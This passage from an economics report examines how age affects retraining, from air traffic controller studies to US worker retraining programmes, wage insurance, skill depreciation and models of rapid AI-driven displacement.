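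Experience seems to have helped both age groups. Cobb and colleagues mention an earlier, unpublished study of 688 trainees who started between 1961 and 1963, in which 72% of men aged 36 or over failed, compared with 33% of younger men. The gap between older and younger men was 39 percentage points in that group and about 20 points among the experienced men, although older men were still two to three times as likely to drop out in both groups. The agency had since changed its courses and selection rules, so experience may not explain all of the improvement.

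### Which parts of the job were harder for older men

Cobb and colleagues looked more closely at 88 of the experienced trainees, chosen to give a more even spread of ages. The men had taken five tests, and scores declined with age much more on some than on others.

| Test | Correlation with age |
|---|---|
| Fast arithmetic | +0.09 |
| Fast air traffic problems | −0.14 |
| Following spoken directions | −0.32 |
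| Matching solid shapes | −0.34 |
| Abstract reasoning and letter sequences | −0.34 |

With only 88 people, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2, but their order fits the difference between fluid and crystallised ability. Older men did worst on puzzles unlike anything in their work. Age made no difference on arithmetic, which everyone had practised since school. The air traffic test had them decide quickly whether an aircraft could change altitude without coming too close to another, which most of them had done for a living. Both of the tests on which older men did best had tight time limits, so speed alone doesn't explain the pattern.

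Course grades followed a similar pattern. Age correlated −0.11 with classroom grades and −0.33 with grades for laboratory exercises, in which trainees worked through traffic problems. The older men seem to have learned the rules about as well as the younger ones but to have had more trouble applying them. Similarly, some adults can sound out every word but read too slowly to use the skill.

The 1971 study also compared men of different ages at one date, so differences between generations could be mistaken for effects of age. A man of 45 in 1969 was born in 1924 and may have had less schooling than a man of 25. The agency had also excused these men from the aptitude test. When Cobb and colleagues examined scores for 301 of them, fewer than 40% of those aged 35 or over reached the normal pass mark, compared with more than half of the younger men. Under its usual standard, the agency may have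 rejected many of the older trainees who failed, whatever their age.

### Experienced controllers and today's age limit

A job that is hard to learn at an older age is not necessarily hard to keep doing. In 1971, Cobb and colleagues cited several studies in which supervisors or peers rated air traffic controllers lower after about 40, regardless of experience. Later research gives reason to doubt that this decline affects safety. In the 2000s, the FAA psychologists Dana Broach and David Schroeder compared records of controllers' errors with staffing records and found no clear increase in errors with age after accounting for experience.

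Nunes and Kramer (2009), in *Experience-Based Mitigation of Age-Related Performance Declines*, gave cognitive tests and simulated traffic tasks to younger and older air traffic controllers and to people of similar ages who had never done the job. Experience gave older controllers limited protection against age-related decline on the general tests, but protected them much better on the simulated traffic, especially in the most complex tasks. This shows that some people can do fast, demanding work late in their careers if they learned it early. The result may not hold for everyone, because controllers who cannot cope tend to leave before they are old.

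The entry limit has barely changed since the agency proposed it. The 1971 study describes a plan to accept people up to age 30, or up to 35 with specialised experience. Today applicants must be under 31, and FAA's *What are the age requirements for individuals with at least 52 weeks* gives a limit of 35 for people with at least 52 weeks of experience as a controller. Some former controllers are exempt. *One of the highest-stress occupations* (John, 2026) reports that the under-31 rule was still in force in November 2026, despite a serious shortage of controllers. A Senate bill would let the agency use controllers past the maximum retirement age (GovExec, *To fix air traffic controller shortage, Congress proposes changing retirement limits*, 2025), but it would not help anyone enter the job at an older age.

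Many young trainees still fail. AVweb's *FAA Budget Request Seeks 2,300 Controller Trainees* reports that more than 30% of trainees at the agency's academy failed in fiscal 2024, and John cites a government estimate that only about 2% of applicants both qualify for training and complete it. The age limit also prevents anyone from testing whether it is still justified. Since the agency no longer trains novices in their forties, the best evidence about them comes from men who were born before the Second World War and learned on equipment that controllers no longer use.

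### When the new job resembles the old one

The air traffic studies suggest that familiar material reduces the effect of age. Charness and colleagues (2001) tested this more directly in *Word-Processing Training and Retraining*. They taught a new word processor to younger, middle-aged and older adults. Some had never used a word processor, and others were switching from a similar program. Age made a large difference among the novices and a smaller one among people with experience.

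Someone who switches word processors already knows that text can be moved, that documents need saving and that there must be a command for underlining. They only have to learn where to find the commands in the new program. A novice has to learn the ideas and the commands together, which puts much more strain on working memory. The experienced user's crystallised ability therefore reduces the need for fluid ability.

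However, participants were not assigned to have experience. Older people who used word processors around 2000 may have been unusually keen on computers or quick to learn, which alone could have narrowed the gap. Prior knowledge is still the more convincing explanation, partly because the controllers' test scores also support it in a different kind of work.

For the clerk, this is a reason to prefer bookkeeping to an unrelated trade. Someone who has handled bills for twenty years already knows what an invoice contains, why a payment might not match it and how to resolve a disputed charge. The clerk would still have to learn double-entry accounts and tax rules, but could relate them to familiar cases. A nursing course would use very little of the clerk's experience beyond calming upset customers, so a 50-year-old clerk would start with almost the same relevant knowledge as a 20-year-old and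 somewhat lower fluid ability.

Learning nursing is still possible. The London taxi trainees learned mostly unfamiliar material in mid-life, although those who qualified needed thousands of hours. When their old knowledge doesn't apply to the new job, older learners lose a head start, and they have fewer working years left to make up for the extra training time.

For a clerk who lost a job to AI, similar work may be just as exposed to AI as the old job. A software engineer, by contrast, can use old knowledge without changing trades, and may even have an advantage over a younger colleague who learns new tools faster but has seen fewer programs fail.

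Long experience is not always enough, though. Of the 88 men in Cobb and colleagues' sample, 12 failed the course, and six of those 12 had worked in air traffic control for ten years or more. This doesn't mean that their experience harmed them, since older men had had more time to build it up. But an employer shouldn't assume that a veteran needs no training in a new system.

### Training methods that help older learners

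*Does method matter*, a meta-analysis of training for older learners, examined lectures, demonstrations to copy and active participation. All three were associated with better performance, so no single teaching method is essential. Small groups were also associated with better performance, but the strongest association was with self-pacing, letting people move on when they are ready. That makes sense if age mainly slows learning. Someone who needs 117 hours for a 100-hour course will learn the material if the course allows the extra time.

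Davenport and colleagues found no sign that pacing or teaching approach changed the relationship between age and training results. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but both could be true if self-pacing helps learners of every age. A 50-year-old would then learn more in a self-paced course than in a fixed one, but so would a 30-year-old, and the gap between them would stay the same. That gap hardly matters to a displaced worker, who needs to reach the standard for the job rather than catch up with younger classmates.

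Self-pacing is harder to arrange when the work must be done at a set speed. A trainee controller could take longer over each exercise at first, but would still have to handle traffic at full speed by the end. Extra time helps only if the trainee keeps getting faster, and an eight-week course gives instructors little chance to tell a slow learner from someone who will never be fast enough. Testing trainees every few weeks and extending the course for those who are still improving would distinguish the two better than an age limit does, though it would cost more.

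## What retraining programmes do for displaced workers

A 50-year-old can usually learn a new job if the course allows enough time, but whether the course raises their earnings depends on employers as much as on the learner. Language classes raised earnings in Framingham and Denmark. Economists have studied vocational retraining for much longer and found less consistent results.

Most of the recent evidence comes from programmes under the US Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the country's main public funder of retraining. WIOA pays for courses, but most participants get only lighter help, such as job matching and careers advice. About 500,000 people a year take part in its two main adult streams, according to *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026). Around 200,000 of them receive training vouchers, at a total cost of $500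 million, or $2,500 each. They can choose from more than 75,000 courses but have no comparable data on how well past students did.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing people's earnings before and after a course nearly always makes the course look good, because people tend to enrol when their earnings are unusually low. Economists call the fall in earnings before training the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978.

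Suppose that the billing clerk used to earn $11,000 a quarter. The insurer cuts the clerk's hours and then the job, so earnings in the last quarter before a bookkeeping course are only $5,000. After the course, the clerk finds work at $9,000 a quarter. The course seems to have raised earnings by $4,000. But a colleague who lost the same job and simply looked for another one went from $5,000 to $8,500. Most of the clerk's recovery would have happened anyway, and the course added about $500:

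effect = (trainee's earnings after − before) − (comparison worker's earnings after − before)

The calculation is accurate only if the comparison worker had similar job prospects to the worker who retrained. People who enrol may be more determined than people who don't, or have savings and childcare that would have helped them find a job anyway, so the calculation may overstate the benefit of retraining. It may also understate the benefit, because people with good prospects may find work before the course begins and never enrol.

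A lottery like the one in Framingham removes this problem. When there is no lottery, researchers usually match each trainee with a non-trainee who is similar in characteristics such as age, education and previous job, then compare their earnings. Matching can only account for what is in the records, and administrative records don't measure determination. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested how much this matters by replacing the control group in a randomised trial of a job programme with people from national surveys. He found that the standard statistical corrections often failed to reproduce the trial's result.

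### What earlier programmes achieved

The largest randomised test of federal training took place under WIOA's predecessor, the Workforce Investment Act. From 2011 to 2013, researchers at Mathematica, a policy research company, assigned more than 30,000 jobseekers in 28 areas to three levels of service. The first group could get every service, including money for training. The second could get one-to-one help from staff but no training money, and the third could use only basic services such as job listings. Help from staff raised earnings, but access to training money produced no detectable further gain over the following 30 months.

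This is the best reason to doubt that federal training works, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Many people who were offered training money never used it, and some who were refused it paid for a course another way, so the groups differed less in the training they received than in what they were offered. The 30 months also included time spent in class. But Jacobs and Canedy cite ten-year evaluations that also suggest no improvement.

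Community college courses did better in Washington State. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied workers who lost their jobs there in the early 1990s, comparing the earnings of those who took courses with the earnings of those who did not. A full year of study raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. A year of technical, mathematical or scientific courses raised them by about 14% for men and 29% for women, while a year of other courses raised them by only 3% to 4%. Workers aged 35 or over had similar percentage gains but fewer years left to benefit. The workers chose whether to study and what to take, so some of the gain may reflect who chose the harder courses.

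Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. It paid for long courses and extended workers' unemployment benefits while they trained. Mathematica compared participants with similar people claiming unemployment benefits and found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year. Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified, and some approved more cases than others. The economist Benjamin Hyman later used this variation to estimate the programme's effect. He found that workers who qualified because they happened to get a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

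Hyman's comparison is probably fairer. People who lose their jobs to imports often live where a whole industry is shrinking, so matching them with ordinary benefit claimants overstates their prospects. Hyman also followed people for longer, which matters because trainees first give up months or years of earnings.

Programmes in other countries also take time to raise employment. In 2018, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 evaluations from around the world and found that training raised the share of people in work by about 2 percentage points in the first year and by 6 to 7 points later. Studies that stop after a few months therefore tend to underestimate the effect of training. These figures are averages across very different programmes, from short classroom courses for young people to long retraining for the unemployed.

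The most impressive trial results come from sectoral programmes, which consult employers in one industry and train people for specific jobs there, such as computer support or health care. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of these programmes in 2022 and found that they raised earnings by roughly an eighth to a third, mainly because participants got better-paid jobs rather than worked more. These programmes screen applicants with tests and interviews, and turn many away. The trials assigned places at random among those who passed, so the comparisons are fair, but they do not show what the programmes would do for the people they reject. Most participants were also low-wage workers trying to get into a better industry rather than experienced workers who had lost a career.

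### Retraining people from AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) used WIOA records to study the jobs that AI is most likely to change, which none of the earlier studies focused on. It linked each trainee's old and new occupations to scores for AI exposure. Karen Ni, one of the economists, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common highly exposed occupations in the sample, so the billing clerk would have been a typical participant.

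The comparison group went to the same kind of public job centre but received only job-search help. The researchers matched each trainee with a person from the comparison pool who left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of the AI exposure scale. Among the people who met those criteria, they chose the closest match on age, sex, race, education, location, income status and several other characteristics. The result therefore measures what training adds to job-search help, rather than its effect compared with no help.

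The main finding of Hyman and colleagues' paper has changed across versions. In August 2025, they first reported that training raised the earnings of workers from highly exposed jobs by about $1,470 a quarter, or 14%, using records from 2012 to 2023. Workers from less exposed jobs gained about a third more. A revised abstract added data from 2024, bringing the total to 1.9 million periods of training, and reported that the gain for highly exposed workers rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022 to 2024. The abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research's site gives $1,000 and $3,000. Both revisions show a much larger gain in the later years, which was not visible in the original estimate because it averaged all the years together.

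Hyman and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to people moving into less exposed work, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI. In the paper's first version, trainees whose target job was highly exposed gained $1,039 a quarter, 29% less than the average gain for highly exposed workers. This suggests that a clerk who trained as a medical assistant would tend to do better than one who trained for a different kind of office job.

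Some people still earn more by moving into jobs that are more exposed to AI. The August version counted an occupation as "AI retrainable" if the workers who left it tended to move into better-paid and more exposed jobs after training. Between 25% and 40% of occupations qualified, depending on the measure. Legal occupations, mostly paralegals, ranked highest on the accompanying index. The index multiplies the change in a worker's AI exposure by a rescaled earnings gain, both relative to the matched worker. Differences in exposure drive most of the ranking, so a high rank is a poor guide to how much more someone from that occupation would earn.

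### How far to trust the $3,000

If the revised paper selects its sample as the first did, its earnings estimates use only some of the 1.9 million periods of training. Local agencies can choose whether to report occupations, and only 22% of training records in the August version had complete occupation codes. After further exclusions, Hyman and colleagues had 108,215 matched periods, about 6% of the total. They found few differences between states that recorded occupations and states that did not.

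Their main sample also included only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before training and the three quarters after it, so it left out anyone who finished a course and never found work. The researchers report almost identical results when they relax this rule. A larger problem is that trainees stayed in the programme one to two quarters longer than the people they were matched with. The estimates begin when each person leaves, so they do not subtract what trainees could have earned in those extra months.

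The follow-up also lasts only three quarters, which is too short to show whether the gains persist. In the international evidence, training looked better after a year or two, so its full benefit may not have appeared yet. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, however, the yearly gains eventually faded.

The hardest objection to answer is that trainees may have been more motivated than the people they were matched with. Caseworkers decide who may enter WIOA training, and Hyman and colleagues argue that this makes entry partly a matter of luck, since similar people may get different caseworkers. They also found that trainees and their matches had similar earnings before training, even though they had not matched people on earnings. Both points weaken the objection, but caseworkers who can approve only some applicants have a strong incentive to pick those who seem likely to succeed. If they did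 this in all years, it could inflate the estimate throughout, but it would not explain why the estimate tripled.

The labour market probably explains much of the increase. Employers were competing hard for workers in 2022, and Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate is worth most when firms have to consider applicants they would normally reject. For example, an employer may hire a former billing clerk as a bookkeeper for the first time if nobody else applies and the clerk has passed a course. But Card and colleagues found some evidence that programmes do better in weak labour markets, so economists have not settled the question. If the tight market did produce the high returns, they are a poor guide to how programmes would do in a recession, and most of the routine jobs lost to earlier automation disappeared in recessions.

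Most of the trainees lost their jobs before ChatGPT existed. In the earlier years, the high-exposure group consisted largely of people in routine office jobs, which ordinary software was already changing. The results therefore don't show how well people retrain after AI has taken their job.

### A less hopeful reading of the same records

Jacobs and Canedy also used WIOA records, but looked at the whole system. Of the roughly 23 million periods of participation they analysed, mostly between 2017 and 2023, only about 5% included any training. The share is low partly because four-fifths of the records come from the basic employment service, which helps people look for work. Among participants with good enough data, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

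To measure success, Jacobs and Canedy gave each person a score between −1 and 1:

score = 0.5 × W − 0.25 × C − 0.25 × M

*W* is the change in earnings, and *C* and *M* are the changes in how much routine mental and manual work the person's job involves. A positive score means that, on balance, the person earns more or does less routine work than before. Even a tiny improvement counts as a success, and the median score was only 0.01.

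By this standard, 61% of people who received training succeeded, compared with 58% of those who did not. The type of training made more difference than whether people received any. The last column of the table is calculated from the share of records in each group that had enough data for a score.

| Type of help | Share who succeeded | Approximate records with a score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58% | 130,000 |
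| Classroom training for an occupation | 59% | 46,000 |
| On-the-job training | 61% | 15,000 |
| Training customised for an employer | 71% | 2,400 |
| Registered apprenticeship | 71% | 1,900 |
| Job readiness training | 73% | 60 |

Classroom training, which makes up more than half of all WIOA training, barely beat no training. Job readiness training had the highest success rate, but that rate is based on about 60 people. The evidence for apprenticeships is more convincing, because apprentices also scored 0.038 higher (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.045) when Jacobs and Canedy matched participants with similar people. In the same analysis, trainees overall scored slightly lower than people who had no training, by 0.009.

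Apprentices differ from other trainees in ways that matching may not capture. They were 28 on average, about eight years younger than other participants, and more of them already had a job when they entered. Even after matching, the groups differed in employment and education. Apprentices also start with an employer who has chosen to hire them, so part of their advantage may come from that selection. Having an employer from the start may equally be why apprenticeships work, since the learner doesn't have to convince one that the certificate has value. This explanation fits the trials of sectoral programmes, which also involve employers from the beginning. Apprenticeships made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24.

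The success rate fell with age, from 61% among people aged 25 to 29 to 53% among those aged 50 to 54 and 47% among those aged 60 to 64. Nearly all the people in these figures received no training, so the pattern mainly reflects how well older people do when they look for work, not how much they learn from training. Older participants were more likely to be unemployed when they entered, and many had higher earnings to recover. A clerk who used to earn $44,000 could find a new job at $38,000 and still be worse off, while a 20-year-old would gain by moving from part-time shop work to a full-time job.

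### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Two studies used records from the same programme to examine different questions. One found that training pays better than ever for exposed workers, and the other found that the training system does little to protect anyone from automation.

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the sample | Trainees and matched non-trainees | All participants, about 5% of whom trained |
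| Outcome | Earnings | Earnings and routine work combined |
| Measure of automation | Tasks that AI could do | Routine tasks |
| Follow-up after leaving | Three quarters | Up to four quarters |

The difference in samples explains most of the contrast in tone. If 95% of participants receive no training, the programme can do little to change people's occupations, however well the training works for the few who get it. The studies also make different comparisons, which could explain why their trends run in opposite directions. The success rate in Jacobs and Canedy fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023, while Hyman and colleagues found that returns were rising. Jacobs and Canedy compare people's new jobs with their old ones, whereas Hyman and colleagues compare trainees with non-trainees. If non-trainees were doing worse by 2023, the gap between the groups could widen even as fewer people overall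 improved on their old jobs.

The measures of automation can also give opposite results for the same person. Truck driving was the most common job after WIOA training, at 16% of trainees. A clerk who becomes a truck driver counts as moving away from AI, because a language model cannot do the new job. But driving involves more routine manual work than answering billing queries, so the same move lowers the clerk's score in Jacobs and Canedy's study. They chose routine work because it describes the automation that people faced between 2017 and 2023, and they acknowledge that someone who moves into less routine work may become more exposed to AI.

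The average trainee's work became slightly more routine, especially manually, which fits the large number of new truck drivers. The paper describes these average changes as small improvements, but its formula subtracts changes in routine work, so a positive change means more routine work. Jobs did become less routine mentally for 39% of trainees and less routine manually for 29%, compared with about 22% of non-trainees.

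The matched estimate of −0.009 may be compatible with a 14% rise in earnings, because the score is not very sensitive to pay. Jacobs and Canedy convert earnings to something close to a logarithm, then rescale them so that the range from lowest to highest equals 1. A 14% pay rise adds about 0.006 to a person's score if earnings range from zero to about $30,000 a quarter, or about 0.013 if the lowest earnings are a few hundred dollars. The gap in routine manual work between trainees and non-trainees lowers trainees' scores by about as much. A trainee could therefore receive the full gain that Hyman and colleagues first reported and still end up with a score near zero.

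Jacobs and Canedy also had enough data to calculate scores for only about 1% of their records, and both studies depend on matching. The earnings estimate is the more useful of the two for the clerk, because it compares training with the clerk's most likely alternative. But the randomised trial found no gain from access to training money, and it is the only one of the three studies that did not rely on assumptions about how determined people were. The safest conclusion is that training closely tied to an employer often raises earnings, and that the return on an average classroom course is uncertain outside a very strong labour market.

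### Who can cope with losing a job

Training is only one influence on what happens to a displaced worker. The index of adaptive capacity by Manning and Aguirre combines four others, each measured for an occupation as a whole:

- savings that workers can reach quickly, after subtracting unsecured debts
- how closely the occupation's skills match those needed in other jobs, especially growing ones
- how many jobs there are in the places where its workers live
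- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which counts against it

The measure of skills starts with ratings of how important each skill and activity is in every occupation. Manning and Aguirre compare an occupation's profile with all the others, then take an average that gives more weight to larger and faster-growing occupations:

T = Σ (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) / Σ (jobs × (1 + growth))

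Each sum runs over the possible destination occupations, and *growth* is the official forecast for 2024 to 2034. An occupation scores well if many of the jobs likely to exist in 2034 need similar skills.

The index converts each of its four components to a standard score, which measures how far the occupation is from the average worker on that component. It then averages the four scores equally and ranks the result from 0 to 100. A score of 30 means the typical worker in that occupation is better placed than 30% of the workforce.

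| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 54% | 30 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 |
| Software testers and quality analysts | 60% | 97 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 |

The billing clerk's work is most like that of the insurance clerks, and the software engineer's work is most like that of the software testers. AI could affect the clerk's and the engineer's tasks to a similar degree, but the engineer would probably have a much easier time after losing a job.

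Estimates of how many workers combine high exposure with low adaptive capacity vary. The figure of 3.3 million comes from the chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The scores above come from the January 2026 working paper, which covers 356 occupations instead of 300 and puts the number at 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workers it covers. In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate that 86% of the 6.1 million are women.

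Workers exposed to AI look resilient in this index largely because they have savings. Across occupations, AI exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with the transferability of skills. Savings help people through unemployment, and they could pay for the kind of months-long study that forced some of London's taxi trainees to give up. But Manning and Aguirre note that there is little evidence that savings lead to better-paid jobs afterwards.

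Older workers have more trouble finding work after losing a job. Among people who lost their jobs around the Great Recession, those aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44. Another study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that four years after mass layoffs, employment was still 3.4 percentage points lower among workers aged 51 to 65 but almost no lower among those under 50, mainly because the younger workers were more willing to move.

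The index has two relevant weaknesses. It scores occupations, so a 30-year-old office clerk in Chicago with savings gets the same score as a 60-year-old clerk in a small town with debts. And most of the research behind it concerns layoffs at particular firms or in particular places. Clerks can apply to other insurers when one insurer closes its billing department, but if every insurer automates billing in the same year, the other jobs that match their skills are disappearing too. Manning and colleagues accept that the number of jobs available may then matter more than anything about the workers.

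### Newer programmes and wage insurance

Concern about AI has prompted new efforts to help workers adapt, such as RAISE US, which began in June 2026. Nobody can yet know how a six-month-old effort affects earnings, since training often takes more than a year to raise them. Counts of people enrolled or certificates awarded will be available much sooner, but they cannot be used to measure that effect, for the same reason that the clerk's $4,000 recovery could not. An organiser with more applicants than places could measure it at little expense by drawing lots, as the Framingham language programme did. Researchers have already tested the general approach. Randomised trials support courses built around particular industries for applicants who pass the screening, and the evidence for apprenticeships is promising but not randomised.

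Wage insurance replaces part of the pay that people lose when they accept a lower-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 or over, covering half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. If the billing clerk had qualified and moved from a $44,000 job to a $36,000 one, the programme would have paid $4,000 a year. Workers got the money only if they took a new job, so the payment rewarded a quick return to work, whereas unemployment benefits stop when someone is hired.

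Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied the wage insurance scheme in 2024 by comparing workers who were just old enough to qualify when they lost their jobs with workers who were slightly too young. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mostly because they spent less time unemployed. In the long run, wage insurance and the programme's training had similar effects on employment and earnings. This is a strong result for older workers, because wage insurance did not require them to spend a year or more in class.

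The scheme covered only people who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, and Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. A version for people displaced by AI would need a rule for who qualifies, which is difficult to set when workers often can't tell why they lost a job. Covering everyone over 50 who is laid off would avoid that problem but cost more. Wage insurance also helps only people who can find another job, because it pays half of the difference in wages. A clerk whose skills no employer wants would get nothing from it until they had learned something else.

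## How the speed of change alters the return to retraining

Whether retraining covers its cost depends on how many years the trainee keeps working and how long employers keep paying for the new skill. Rapid technological change can make the skill lose its value sooner. It can also push so many people into retraining at once that they wait longer for a place and face more competition for jobs afterwards.

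### What one worker can expect

In 1967 the economist Yoram Ben-Porath described learning as an investment that people pay for first and earn back over the rest of their working lives. In a simplified version, which lets the skill lose value over time, retraining pays if

g × (1 − e^(−(r + d)H)) / (r + d) > C

- *g* is the extra amount a person earns each year at first because of the training.
- *r* is the discount rate, which reflects how much less a dollar next year is worth than a dollar now.
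- *d* is the rate at which the skill loses its value each year.
- *H* is the number of working years left after the course.
- *C* is the cost, including wages lost during study.

The left side adds up the future gains in today's money. When *d* is high, a skill loses its value in the labour market quickly. If *d* is 20% a year, the gain halves in about three and a half years.

Suppose a course costs $40,000, mostly in lost wages, and at first raises earnings by $6,000 a year, which is close to Hyman and colleagues' original estimate of $1,470 a quarter. The table shows the present value of the gains at a 3% discount rate.

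| Working years left | Skill keeps its value | Skill loses 10% a year | Skill loses 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $105,500 | $44,400 | $26,000 |
| 15 | $72,500 | $39,600 | $25,300 |
| 8 | $42,700 | $29,800 | $21,900 |

If the skill lasts, a 40-year-old who plans to retire at 65 gets back more than two and a half times the cost of the course, and a 57-year-old slightly more than breaks even. If the skill loses 20% of its value a year, both lose money, and the 40-year-old's 17 extra working years are worth only about $4,000. Retraining therefore makes less sense for a 40-year-old learning a short-lived skill than for a 57-year-old learning a lasting one.

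The 50-year-old clerk has about 15 working years left, so this course breaks even if the skill loses just under 10% of its value a year. For a 40-year-old, the limit is only about 12%, so being ten years younger gives little protection against a skill that goes out of date.

Rapid change can also raise *g* by reducing what people earn if they don't retrain. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) uses the skill requirements in online job advertisements to estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. New jobs in people's old occupations require skills they lack, so they move to lower-paid work that still uses the skills they have. A course that taught the missing skills might recover some of the lost earnings. But if employers' requirements keep changing at the same pace, those skills will also go out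 of date, so a large loss of earnings does not guarantee a large return to retraining.

### How long skills keep their value

The best evidence on how long skills last comes from technical jobs. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) analysed 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if at least 1,000 advertisements listed it in 2019 and it was absent or at least twenty times rarer in 2007. When they compared advertisements by the same employer for the same occupation in the same area, 29% of those from 2019 listed at least one new skill. The share was 47% in computing and mathematical jobs, but under 20% in education, law and social services.

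Long experience did not exempt people from learning the new skills. In technical fields, employers asked for a new skill in about 41% of advertisements, both for beginners and for people with at least 12 years' experience. In other fields, the share was 29% for beginners and 24% for people with four or more years' experience.

Workers can maintain their earnings even when employers stop advertising for one of their skills. About 16% of computing advertisements in 2007 asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as the animation software Adobe Flash. Demand for Flash collapsed after Apple announced that it would not support the program, but Deming and Noray cite a study which found that programmers' wages did not fall, because they quickly learned other tools. Their broader ability to program kept its value.

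Computer science and engineering graduates earn about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers and still earn 33% more at 50. The premium for business graduates falls from 38% to 20% over the same period. Over about 25 years, the premiums shrink by roughly 1% and 2.5% a year, far below the 10% at which the clerk's course stops paying. But these graduates kept learning at work, and some moved into occupations that change more slowly, so the figures may understate how fast their original skills lost value. The figures also compare people of different ages, so differences between generations may affect them.

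Estimates based on individual skills suggest much faster losses. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites the labour-market data company Lightcast, which found that the skills employers requested in the average US job changed by 37% between 2016 and 2021. Even if all of that change were old skills becoming worthless, the loss would be about 9% a year. Some of it must have been employers adding requirements, so the true rate was probably lower. More recently, 35% of entry-level advertisements have come to require AI skills.

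*AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) repeats an estimate that technical skills lose half their value in about two and a half years, or 28% a year. At that rate, the $40,000 course would be worth only $19,500 to a 40-year-old. The same rate would shrink a computing graduate's 45% premium to about 3% in ten years without further learning. Yet much of the premium remains at age 50, so either the estimate is too pessimistic or people replace their skills nearly as fast as they lose them.

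The clerk can count on new skills lasting a long time only if he or she gets a job and keeps learning in it. Someone who finishes a bookkeeping course but never finds work as a bookkeeper cannot pick up each new accounting program. Most of this evidence also predates capable AI agents. Past changes usually replaced one tool with another that still needed a skilled user, so they are a weak guide to how long a skill lasts when AI can do most of the work.

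Experience may also lose value unevenly. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a model of AI and the returns to experience, separates practical knowledge that transfers to working with AI from routines tied to older technology. In the model, AI makes the transferable knowledge more valuable and the routines obsolete. If people gain most of their transferable knowledge early but keep accumulating routines, AI raises the value of another year of experience for newer workers and lowers it for veterans. Nobody has yet measured when in a career the effect changes from positive to negative.

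### What happens when many people retrain at once

The formula treats the clerk as the only person retraining. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models what happens when millions of people need new work at once. It compares transitions that automate the same amount of work at different speeds, so any difference in outcomes comes from speed alone.

Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. The number of workers displaced each year, as a share of the workforce, is

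i × κ × a × (1 − a)

Here *i* is the share of all work that employers eventually automate, *a* is the fraction of that automation that has already happened, and *κ* (kappa) sets the speed. Levy Yeyati assumes that *i* is 35% and starts the model when a tenth of that automation has happened. On the slower path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level, and displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce a year. On the faster path, adoption takes 4.4 years and displacement peaks at 8.75% a year. Both paths eventually displace 31.5% of the workforce.

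Displaced workers then need training places, teachers, advice and job openings, all of which are limited. The number who return to work each year is

Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U / Z))

where *U* is the number of displaced workers still retraining or looking for work, and *Z* is the most that the system can handle in a year. The figure of 1.26 comes from WIOA records and implies that someone who faces no queue takes about nine and a half months. In the main scenario *Z* is 2.6% of the workforce a year, equal to peak displacement on the slower path. The next table works out what the formula implies for queues of different lengths.

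| Displaced workers in the queue | Return to work each year | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the workforce | 1.0% | 12 months |
| 5% of the workforce | 2.4% | 25 months |
| 10% of the workforce | 2.6% | 46 months |

When the queue is ten times as long, only 2.6 times as many people get through it each year, so each person waits nearly four times as long.

People who finish retraining then compete for jobs in the sectors that are still hiring. Under the model's assumptions, wages in those sectors fall by about 9% once an extra 10% of the workforce has moved in. Longer waits and lower wages make it less attractive to keep trying. Workers occasionally get the chance to leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early, and they take it if it seems better than staying in the queue.

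Cutting the transition from 14.6 to 4.4 years raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force persistently from 8% to 26%. If capacity is half as large, the same cut raises the share from 24% to 45%.

Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates how large those gains would have to be to offset the harm to workers. In the main scenario, full adoption would have to raise labour productivity by 12.0% for the faster path to break even in economic output. The threshold falls to 7.2% if the calculation also gives some value to the time of people who stop working. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of the gain from AI, which are 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest exceeds 7.2%, and none reaches 12.0%.

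An employer deciding when to automate has little reason to consider how layoffs lengthen the queue. At the slower path's peak, displacing one more worker costs society the equivalent of 2.5 years of average earnings. About half of that cost falls on others in the queue, who wait longer or give up. Five years later, the cost to others is about a third as large, so delaying some automation could help even if the same jobs eventually disappear.

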